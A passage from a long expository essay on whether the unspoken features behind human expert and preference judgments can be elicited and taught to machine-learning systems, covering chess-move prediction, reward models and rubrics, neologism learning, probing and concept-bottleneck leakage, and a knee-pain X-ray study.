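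Each version of Maia was best at predicting players of the level it had learned from. Players of similar strength must therefore share some choices, including mistakes, that change as players improve. Adding search, which makes an engine stronger, made Maia's predictions worse. This suggests that people choose many moves from what they notice at once rather than from long calculation, although it could also mean that they calculate differently from a computer.

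*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with a single model for all levels, trained on 169 million games. The researchers also tested it on games between players of different strengths, where people may choose differently depending on their opponent.

Maia doesn't identify the features behind the moves it predicts. It may have learned what players sense in a position, but it may also have learned habits, such as popular opening moves. Researchers could look for positions in which Maia confidently predicts a move that a strong engine rejects, then ask players to explain their choice, as the Ljubljana group did with bishops.

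*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind people's moves. The paper uses Maia as a baseline and reports a 25% improvement from features based on players' behaviour. If other researchers confirm this result, descriptions of how people think may still help a system imitate them, even though engines no longer need such descriptions to win.

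## Can the features behind judgments of language be elicited?

Nearly everyone can sense that a sentence in their native language is wrong, whereas a chess player needs years of practice to sense that a position is bad. English speakers accept "She gave the library a book", "She gave a book to the library" and "She donated a book to the library", but "She donated the library a book" sounds odd to most of them, and few could explain why. Linguists have linked the difference to the Latin origin of verbs such as "donate", but people who know no Latin notice the difference too.

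Language models have learned most distinctions of this kind without anyone explaining them. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", where "deserved" and "expected" should be likely and "grapes" very unlikely. After each guess, a training program adjusts the model to make the word that came next more probable. Every word of the text therefore serves as a label that nobody has to add.

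Suppose that after "she donated", the gift comes next 98% of the time and the recipient 2% (the figures are invented). The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. A model that assigns equal probability to the gift and the recipient has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.10 for a model that has learned the true proportions. Training therefore pushes the model to treat "donate" differently from "give", although no one has marked any sentence as wrong.

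This works well for grammar because people rarely write what sounds wrong to them, and because grammar affects almost every sentence. Even small models now write fluently. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, work themes such as islands or payments into its answers to questions. Its answers averaged between 1.97 and 2.00 out of 2 for fluency. The scores came from another language model, though, and Gemma had also been trained further to follow instructions.

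Tone, humour, good writing and tact are harder to learn this way. Text contains both good and bad jokes, and a model trained to predict the next word has to learn to continue both. It may learn to tell them apart without learning which kind people want. Tact also depends on the reader, whose reaction is usually missing from the text.

These judgments are not purely personal. *LitBench* (2025), a paper on evaluating short stories, cites psychological studies in which expert writers agreed closely in ranking poetry and prose. But *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) warns that reasonable judges can disagree about subtle differences in creative writing, and that collecting seven times as many judgments does not remove this disagreement.

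### Choosing the better of two texts

Developers often teach such judgments by showing people two replies and asking which is better. As with triplet judgments, nobody has to name a feature. A reward model then learns to give each text a score, r, that predicts the choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose three letters of condolence, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula predicts that people will prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores as it does for a robot's feature traces, which use another form of the same formula. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well, developers train a language model to write texts with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

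Adding 10 to all three scores would not change any prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that comparisons show only the differences between scores, so a score is not an absolute measure of quality. If people compare only tactless letters, the least tactless one still gets the highest score.

A comparison, like a label, doesn't fully specify the features behind it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes rather than its early place in the alphabet, but a standard reward model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

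Some comparisons reflect no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when both replies have strengths and weaknesses, people may form a judgment on the spot from whichever aspect they happen to notice. When the content is routine, such as a greeting, they may choose only because the task requires an answer. The paper recommends letting people answer "unsure".

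### Writing the criteria down

A rubric is a list of written criteria. A person or a language model checks which criteria a text meets, and the text's score is

S = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the text meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. A rubric for letters of condolence might give 3 points for mentioning the dead person by name, 2 for offering practical help and 1 for avoiding advice. A letter that meets the first and third criteria scores 4/6, and one that meets the second and third scores 3/6, so the first letter ranks higher.

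*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can derive a comparison from two rubric scores, but a comparison doesn't show which criteria each text met. Rubrics therefore carry more information than comparisons, if somebody can name the right criteria. A form letter with the name filled in and an offer of help at the end could meet all three criteria above and still hurt the recipient.

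*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) makes two objections to rubrics for creative work. First, a rubric's criteria are fixed in advance, but a good text may succeed in a way nobody anticipated. Second, a judgment that a work is right as a whole may depend on how its parts interact, which a weighted sum of separate scores cannot capture.

Experts can also name the relevant features and still misstate how much each one counts. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 48 rubrics that experts had written for two collections of tasks. Ten of the rubrics gave more of the score to requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential.

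### How much of a preference fits in a rubric?

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of the two approaches. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million judgments that people had made for their own purposes, such as accepting a scientific paper, giving a story an award or upvoting a joke. For each of 42 tasks, they trained one model to predict the judgments from written criteria and another to predict them from the criteria and the full text. If the second model predicts better, it is using something in the text that the criteria do not capture.

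By the paper's measure, written criteria could account for at least 85% of preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The paper also describes humour as "highly articulable", which is inconsistent with this result. Individual tasks varied a good deal, with gaps of 8% to 26% even in mathematics. The gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment, and larger for community votes than for selections by editors or juries.

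A gap could simply mean that the researchers had not found the right criteria. They used four methods to propose criteria and estimated how much the undiscovered ones would add. The main part of the estimate is

G · μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement from the last round of new criteria, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that nobody had made before. If the last round improved accuracy by 0.5 percentage points and 20% of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria would add about 0.5 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.125 points. This estimate assumes that searches find the most useful criteria first. Spangher and colleagues add an allowance for rare but valuable criteria, which, like the chick sexers' rare types, are the most likely to be missing.

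The researchers do not claim that the gap measures tacit knowledge. The full model might also use irrelevant clues, such as signs of when someone posted a joke, although they tried to remove these. Language models proposed the criteria, so an editor or comedian might find adequate words where these methods did not. But the full model may have missed some unnamed features, in which case the gap underestimates tacit knowledge.

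Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about rubrics. Their method starts from pairs of replies with known preferences:

1. A language model proposes criteria that explain why people preferred one reply.
2. The model judges the pair again using these criteria. If it picks the wrong reply, it revises them.
3. A program selects criteria that differ as much as possible from one another, and the researchers' system arranges them under a few broad headings.

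With the rubric that resulted from 70 pairs, a language model chose the better reply 80.91% of the time on RewardBench2, a standard test. A reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%.

However, the rubric raised the language model's score by 6.54 points, so the model must have scored about 74.4% without it, while guessing would score about 25%. The model had already learned most of what the test requires, and the 70 pairs mainly helped it apply that knowledge. Xie and colleagues' tests also cover chat, reasoning, coding and safety, where Spangher and colleagues would expect verbal descriptions to work fairly well. The two results are compatible if general helpfulness is easier to describe than what makes a story gripping.

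Rubrics do not always help. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. Comparing texts seems to produce better criteria than listing criteria in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that adds criteria throughout a language model's training by comparing replies. The system improved results by up to 8 percentage points over rubrics that people had written beforehand. The experts in the bad-bishop study likewise thought of new features when they saw a position their rules could not explain.

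Spangher and colleagues found that when a model put more emphasis on written criteria, it lost some of the preference that the criteria did not capture. Putting more emphasis on that preference did not make the model lose the criteria. If this holds generally, developers who replace comparisons with a rubric may lose the unnamed features without noticing, because the rubric scores would still look good.

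### Features that nobody meant to reward

Once people have made thousands of comparisons, researchers can look for the features behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles from people's choices and uses language models to test those principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and use them to train a model.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders instead. They subtracted the representation of one reply from that of the other so that the learned features would describe differences between replies. A language model named each feature from five pairs in which the feature was strongly active. A second language model then used the name to judge new pairs, and the researchers discarded any feature whose activity did not match these judgments. They then estimated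 how each remaining feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

The table shows some results from five of the seven collections they examined:

| Collection | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | 45% |
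| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
| Reddit | Gives encouragement or anecdotes instead of practical advice | +10 points | 18% |

Developers presumably did not intend to reward several of these features. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and voters usually preferred the unsafe alternative. When Movva and colleagues reversed the preferences in 1,000 such pairs, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no significant loss elsewhere.

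The examples suggest that people disliked the replies that mentioned sustainability because it had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, because the comparisons fit that rule as well as they fit a rule against irrelevant mentions.

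People can favour a feature in one setting and dislike it in another. A flippant joke made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A system trained on a mixture of these collections gets contradictory evidence about humour unless it also learns which audience it is writing for.

The named features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The other third may include unnamed features, but much of it was probably missing from the start, because the features retained only 84% of what the original representations could predict. The method also discards features whose names don't work, so it cannot reveal a feature that can't be described. It found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as inverse constitutional AI, and identified the preference for unsafe replies, which the older method missed.

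Some annotators had explained their choices. A language model matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one of the four features active in the pair being judged, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. People's stated reasons were therefore somewhat related to the features that predicted their choices, though many of the matches could have been due to chance.

### Asking people to correct the inference

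A system can also ask the person directly. Belinda Li and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model could learn a user's preferences through free-form conversation. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a more structured exchange, in which the system tells people what it has inferred from each choice and lets them correct it.

A language model first listed reasons for choosing each of many options and condensed the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films or "privacy" for moral dilemmas. For each dimension, the researchers then found a direction in the options' representations, similar to a concept vector. In two experiments, 450 people judged dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and some saw three proposed inferences after each choice. Those who did could confirm an inference, remove it, or change its strength on a scale from "skip" to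 "love".

| Change to the preference model | Accuracy on dilemmas | Accuracy on films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding inferences that people confirmed or removed | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding inferences whose strength people could change | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The second and third rows show improvements over the named dimensions alone. Corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices. The one negative result was not statistically significant. People in that group still clearly preferred the summary of their taste that included their corrections, even though it predicted their choices no better, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. A system that questions users should therefore check its conclusions against their later choices instead of relying on their approval.

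The named dimensions predicted choices at least as well as the same number of directions chosen only because the options varied most along them. Requiring names therefore did not make predictions worse in these experiments, but it might for judgments of writing. Ten dimensions covered about 15% of the variation among dilemmas or films, while 15 dimensions covered only 6% of the variation among language models' replies. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the method on replies with human participants.

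### Teaching a model a new word

If no existing word fits a feature, researchers can give the model a new one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed a way to do this that is now called neologism learning. A language model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word (a token) that it can read. The method has four steps:

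1. Researchers add a new token to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an unrelated word.
2. They add a request such as "Give me a ~x answer" to many questions, where ~x stands for the new token. Each question comes with one reply that has the desired feature and one that lacks it.
3. Training changes only the new embedding, so that the replies with the feature become more probable. Everything else in the model stays fixed.
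4. The researchers ask the model what the new word means.

Users can combine the new word with ordinary words, and the model behaves exactly as before when they leave it out. In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the replies to which a version of Gemma gave the highest and lowest scores. When requests used the new word with "extremely" to ask for good answers, the replies averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring. Adding "not" lowered the average to 3.2, although the training had never included "not".

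They trained another word to make repeated answers more varied. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had about a 20% chance of finding the right number, whereas random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. The new word raised Gemma's chance substantially.

The follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple concepts, each on 2,100 examples. Gemma then answered twelve questions about each word, and a larger model turned the answers into a description. To test the description, the researchers put it in a request in place of the new word, a procedure they call plug-in evaluation. Biederman and Shiffrar used the same logic when they tested whether novices could sort chicks with an instruction sheet. In the table, 0% means replies were no different from Gemma's usual ones, and 100% means they showed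 the concept as strongly as the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

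The descriptions usually worked almost as well as the word itself, which is surprising because Gemma had seen examples but no definitions. The exception was "like". Gemma had learned to use "like" far more often, but the description of the new word conveyed only a third of the effect. Gemma had learned something it could not fully describe, much as chick sexers can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how.

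The descriptions may be less direct evidence of what Gemma can report than they appear. If Gemma's answers to the twelve questions displayed the concept without describing it, the larger model could still have inferred it from them. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like". Hewitt's summary of the research, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, acknowledges that nobody has established when such self-descriptions work.

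A description can be useless to a person and still be good enough for another machine to apply. Some of Gemma's synonyms made no sense to people, such as "lack" for an early version of the single-sentence word. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked for "a lack answer" and the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4.

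The method also worked for a concept that is hard to put into words: replies to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference reply. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time when given the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. But five examples worked better for short replies (92% against 74%), so a new word is not always the best way to convey a feature.

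### Are existing words enough?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that human words fit machine concepts badly because people and machines divide up the world differently. A familiar label can mislead. For example, researchers once found a single number inside a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt et al. think a new word would have reminded people that the machine's version of sentiment probably differs from ours. A useful new word also has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

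One of several objections they consider is that as models grow, they will come to share our concepts, which is close to the natural abstractions hypothesis. They reply that models that surpass people will probably develop more concepts that people lack, as AlphaZero seems to have done in chess. This is plausible for machine concepts, but it does not show that a large model lacks the human ones.

Another objection is that a complete map of a network's internal mechanisms would make new words unnecessary. The reply is that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still do not fully understand how it works.

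A third objection is that a long enough description in existing words can convey any concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede this, but argue that long descriptions are impractical. If English had no word for "house", people would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and they could not form words such as "houseboat". The follow-up's results partly support the objection, since descriptions in ordinary English worked nearly as well as the new words on average. However, the researchers had first defined all seven concepts in English, by asking a language model for short answers, flattery and so on.

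A harder test, which neither paper tried, would start from a feature that people recognize but cannot define. People could collect letters of condolence that strike the right tone and others that don't, and researchers could train a new word on both sets. Other people would then judge the letters that the model wrote when given the word. The word could also go wrong in the same ways as any label. If the letters with the right tone happened to be shorter, for example, it might mean little more than "short".

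## Does the trained system use the elicited features, and is it better for it?

A developer can elicit a feature successfully and still end up with a system that ignores it. A new word meant to convey the right tone might only mean "short", and a network trained on a chick sexer's circles might use the colour of the bump. The statement that a system "uses" a feature can mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

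- The feature can be read from the system's representation. The test is a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the feature from the representation.
- Changing the feature changes the answer. The test is an intervention, in which a researcher alters the feature and, as far as possible, nothing else.
- The system follows the feature when a rival feature points to the opposite answer. The test is a conflict test, such as a photograph of a cow on sand.

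### One probe result, three different systems

Suppose three systems represent each photograph of a chick by the same two numbers. The first, a, is 1 if the bump bulges and −1 if it is flat. The second, b, ranges from −1 for a dark photograph to 1 for a bright one. In the training data, every male has a bulging bump and appears in a bright photograph, and every female has a flat bump and appears in a dark one. Each system classifies a chick as male when its score is above 0.

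| Score | Can a probe read the bulge? | Score when a changes from 1 to −1 (with b at 0.2) | Answer for a bulging bump in a dark photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Yes | 0.2 → 0.2 | Female |
| a + 2b | Yes | 1.4 → −0.6 | Female |
| 2a + b | Yes | 2.2 → −1.8 | Male |

All three systems get every training photograph right and pass the probe. The system with the score b ignores the bulge. The one with the score a + 2b passes the intervention, because the bulge determines the answer when the brightness is nearly neutral, but it follows the brightness when the two conflict. Only the system with the score 2a + b passes all three tests.

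The probe itself needs varied training photographs, because if a researcher trained it on the original ones, it could predict the bulge from the brightness without using *a*.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the disconnect between the probe and the system as a main limitation of the method. It reviews one study that concluded probes can find features a system uses and another that concluded they don't always do so. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. Probes could read the count accurately from certain parts of the final layer, but replacing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding parts changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

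*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a representation into features, then ranked the features by how much they mattered to a probe and, separately, by how much they affected the system's output. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe, or the same number chosen at random.

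Interventions can mislead too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates them by completeness (whether they fully change the intended property) and selectivity (whether they leave other properties alone). In the chick example, an intervention that lowered a and b together would change the first system's answer and make it look as if that system used the bulge.

### Conflict tests for a feature without a name

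To check whether a system recognizes cows by the grass around them, a developer can test it on photographs of cows on sand. If experts can't name the feature they use, they can still sort cases by it, and the developer only has to name the feature the system might be using instead. Suppose a developer suspects that a system for sexing chicks relies on brightness, calling chicks in bright photographs male. A chick sexer could sort the photographs by whether the chick looks male, and the developer could then test the system on dark photographs of chicks that look male and bright photographs of chicks that look female.

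This method is sensitive to the sexer's mistakes when conflicts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 photographs contain a real conflict and the sexer is right 90% of the time, the developer would keep 45 of the real conflicts, along with 95 photographs that only appear to contain one because the sexer misjudged them. A system that followed the right feature perfectly would then agree with the sexer on only 45 of the 140. If two equally accurate sexers made independent mistakes and the developer kept only photographs on which both reported a conflict, about 40 of the 50 photographs kept would contain a real one.

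The developer can avoid searching for rare cases by making counterfactual pairs. For example, the developer could darken the photographs of male chicks, ask the sexer whether they still look male, and see whether the system changes its answer. Altering the unnamed feature itself is harder. Researchers could try the method that Ludwig and Mullainathan used on mug shots, with the sexer's judgments in place of the judges' decisions. The sexer would have to confirm that the chick now looked different, and even then something else might have changed along with the feature.

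Darkening the photographs tests only a rival feature that somebody has already thought of. Training two classifiers to disagree, as DivDis does, can reveal conflicts with unsuspected rival features, but only if the classifiers happen to learn them.

### Information hidden in a concept's score

A concept bottleneck model has to derive its answer from its scores for named concepts, but this doesn't guarantee that it uses those concepts as intended. The score for a concept may contain more information than its name suggests, a problem called information leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, because the team helped it to answer "male".

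Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues measured leakage using images of handwritten digits (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021). They removed every 4 and 5, then trained a network to estimate the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. The correct probability was always zero. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two estimates. It should have done no better than chance, which was 50%, but it scored 69%.

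The researchers finished training the first network before they introduced the task involving odd and even digits, so it was not trained to store information about that distinction. But it gives a digit that looks slightly like a 4 a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than one that looks nothing like a 4. The second network learned to use the information about a digit's overall shape in these small differences.

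In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the concept model only two concepts, whether the first quantity was positive and whether the second was. These determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, the answer depends on the third quantity, so a model that knows only the two concepts has to guess. If we pick a "yes" case and a "no" case at random, the concepts disagree in both cases a quarter of the time, and such a model then ranks the two correctly half the time. Its best possible AUC should therefore be 1 − ¼ × ½, or 0.875, and a network trained on the true concept values achieved this. The concept model reached 0.999, because its scores for the first two quantities had come to carry information about the third during training.

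One remedy is to round every score to "yes" or "no". In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models given deliberately irrelevant concepts reached high accuracy with unrounded scores, but their accuracy fell to around 50% after rounding. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even rounded scores can leak information if there are enough of them. They also tried giving the model an extra number to represent the missing concept, but the named scores still contained information about other concepts.

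### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) explain why leakage matters in medicine in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts that these concepts don't cover. The model may learn to encode information about the spread in its grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade will then unknowingly erase that information, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

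They measure the leakage in concept i by

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true value of the concept, ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, and y is the right answer. I is mutual information and H is entropy. If the concept's true value provides 0.2 bits of information about a yes-or-no answer with an entropy of 1 bit, and the model's score provides 0.7 bits, the leakage is 0.5.

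Accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on information beyond the concepts. In one comparison, two models were about equally accurate, both at predicting the concepts (99.3% and 99.5%) and at predicting the final answer (99.0% and 99.1%). Parisini and colleagues then replaced the predicted concepts with their true values. The first model did as well as a final step trained on true concepts, but the second fell 30 percentage points short because it had learned to depend on information that the true values do not contain. Across eight tests, the correlation between the measure of this leakage and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for simple artificial images.

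A low leakage score does not by itself show that a system uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052, 0.098, 0.108 and 0.002 for four designs. The design that scored 0.002 predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to how the design reaches its answer.

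*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. It compares two models that identified bird species using 22 concepts. The model that used only the concepts was right 48% of the time, while the one that also had 500 unnamed numbers was right 73% of the time.

To make the second model use its concepts, he added a penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts had their true values. Correcting its concepts then improved its answers. For each species, he also compared the two models' five most heavily weighted inputs. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two versions of the concepts-only model trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

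This is good evidence that a model can contain extra information and still use its named concepts. It does not show what the 500 numbers contain. They could include a valid feature that experts cannot name or a shortcut such as the background. Correcting the named concepts would not reveal which, but a conflict test might.

### Do automatic methods find the parts that experts care about?

Many methods explain a system's answer by dividing the input into groups of pixels, words or moments in time and rating each group's importance. The explanation makes little sense to an expert if the groups do not match anything the expert recognises. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) tests this more basic requirement. FIX, which stands for "Features Interpretable to eXperts", measures how well the groups match features that experts recognise on six datasets.

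In two of the collections, the expert features are marked regions, such as the liver and gallbladder in images of surgery. For these, the alignment of an extracted group g is its overlap with the best-matching marked region g*:

A(g) = max |g ∩ g*| / |g ∪ g*|

The numerator counts the pixels in both, and the denominator counts the pixels in either. For each pixel, the benchmark averages A(g) over the groups that contain it, or assigns 0 if no group does. The FIXScore is the average of these values over all pixels.

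Suppose an image has ten pixels, and an expert marks pixels 1–4 as one organ and 5–10 as another. A method that groups pixels 1–5 and 6–10 has overlaps of 4/5 and 5/6 with the expert's groups, so its FIXScore is about 0.82. A method that puts the whole image in one group doesn't separate the organs at all, but it still scores 0.6 because the larger organ covers six of the ten pixels.

The other four collections have no marked regions, so the researchers worked with experts to devise formulas. For example, cosmologists study maps of matter in terms of dense clusters and nearly empty voids, so a group scores well if it contains only one of these. The table shows the results for the two trivial methods and the best of the others:

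| Data | Everything in one group | Random groups | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Maps of matter | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Light from exploding stars and similar objects | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Politeness | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because the formulas differ. Within rows, the methods did poorly. None beat the single group on the surgery images, and the best method for the maps of matter was barely better than random groups. For politeness and emotion, the best method treated each word as its own group.

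FIX mostly tests features that experts can name, such as the gallbladder. The marked regions in the chest X-rays came from another trained model rather than radiologists. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a system relies on the groups, or whether it would be more accurate if it did. But methods that struggle to isolate a gallbladder seem unlikely to isolate a texture that nobody can outline.

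### Are human features worth having?

The best argument for using human features is that they exclude many rules that fit the training data by accident. Training on similarity judgments made vision networks more robust and helped them learn categories from a single example. People's attention maps also improved a classifier when there were few training pictures. However, the similarity judgments mostly reflected features that the general public can name, so these results are weak evidence about an expert's unnamed features. The advantage may also shrink when data are plentiful, since AlphaZero learned its features from games against itself and became stronger than any human player.

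A study of knee pain shows that a system can gain by learning from something other than experts' judgments. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, a joint disease, on a scale from 0 to 4 that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, causes the extra pain, or the grades miss something inside it.

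To find out, researchers trained a network to predict patients' own reports of pain from their X-rays. They used 25,049 images for training and tested the network on 11,320 images from 1,295 other patients. The table shows the gaps in pain between groups of patients, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Groups | Gap in pain | Gap after allowing for radiologists' grades | Gap after allowing for the network's predictions |
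|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's predictions for 43%. The predictions remained related to pain after the researchers allowed for race, income and education, so the network was not merely inferring patients' race from the X-rays. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists record explained 73% of the variation in the predictions. But allowing for all of them did not weaken the link between the predictions and pain, so the network was doing more than giving new weights to known signs.

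The choice of training patients also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while networks trained on diverse groups of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites this study as an example of an algorithm built specifically to remedy a disparity. Patients with higher grades are more likely to get a new knee. If doctors used the network's predictions instead of the grades, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

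The result is stronger evidence against relying on the standard grades than against using human features in general. Radiologists might sense the missing signs without recording them, and nobody asked them to predict pain. The researchers also trained the network to predict the 19 recorded features along with the pain, to guide it towards medically meaningful properties, so human features may have helped it find what the grades left out. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and nobody knows which features it used.

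Some of the features people rely on are biases that a system should not copy. The judges' responses to grooming and heavy faces are probably examples. A developer who has data on outcomes can check whether an elicited feature predicts them, but this check depends on choosing the right outcome. For example, a system trained to match radiologists' grades could have matched them perfectly and still missed the cause of many patients' pain.

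### Must a system explain what people cannot?

Even if radiologists can't fully explain their own judgments, that is no reason to give up on understanding how a system reaches its answers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has pointed out that people cannot say exactly how they recognise a handwritten 2. In *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse your uninterpretable model*, Jessica Hullman discusses a reply by her co-blogger Keith. He argues that people's minds are part of a reality that may always be too complex to understand, whereas a prediction model is an abstraction that people build and can choose to keep simple. A navigator, for example, can use flat triangles for short distances and spherical triangles for long ones, and understand both, without understanding everything about the Earth.

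Keith adds that a simple model is often as accurate as a complex one. When many models fit a dataset about equally well, developers can show experts several that are easy to interpret and ask which seem likely to work on new cases. A reader of the post reported that a simple formula predicted the fire risk of electrical equipment as well as his more complex models did.

Hullman agrees with much of Keith's argument but is not sure she understands the distinction between models and reality. She notes that a single unit in a neural network is a simple abstraction, but understanding it may not help anyone understand the whole network. The argument is most convincing for tables in which every column means something. An interpretable model of a mammogram would need a named measure of whatever the radiologist senses, and if nobody has one, the model has to leave the feature out.

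The opposing view is that results matter more than explanations. Vector Institute's *Machine Learning Interpretability* describes Hinton's hypothetical case of a patient who can choose a black-box machine surgeon with a 90% success rate. If human surgeons succeed less often, refusing the machine because its decisions cannot be explained would lead to more deaths. Patients also already accept human surgeons who cannot describe everything they do.

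The case depends on the 90% holding for the next patient. A system that detects collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them can have an excellent record and still fail on untreated patients. Human experts make this kind of mistake too, but many hospitals may use copies of the same system, which would all fail on the same kinds of patients. Knowing which features a system uses would help developers predict such failures. Where nobody can name those features, developers can at least require both the system and the experts to pass conflict tests.
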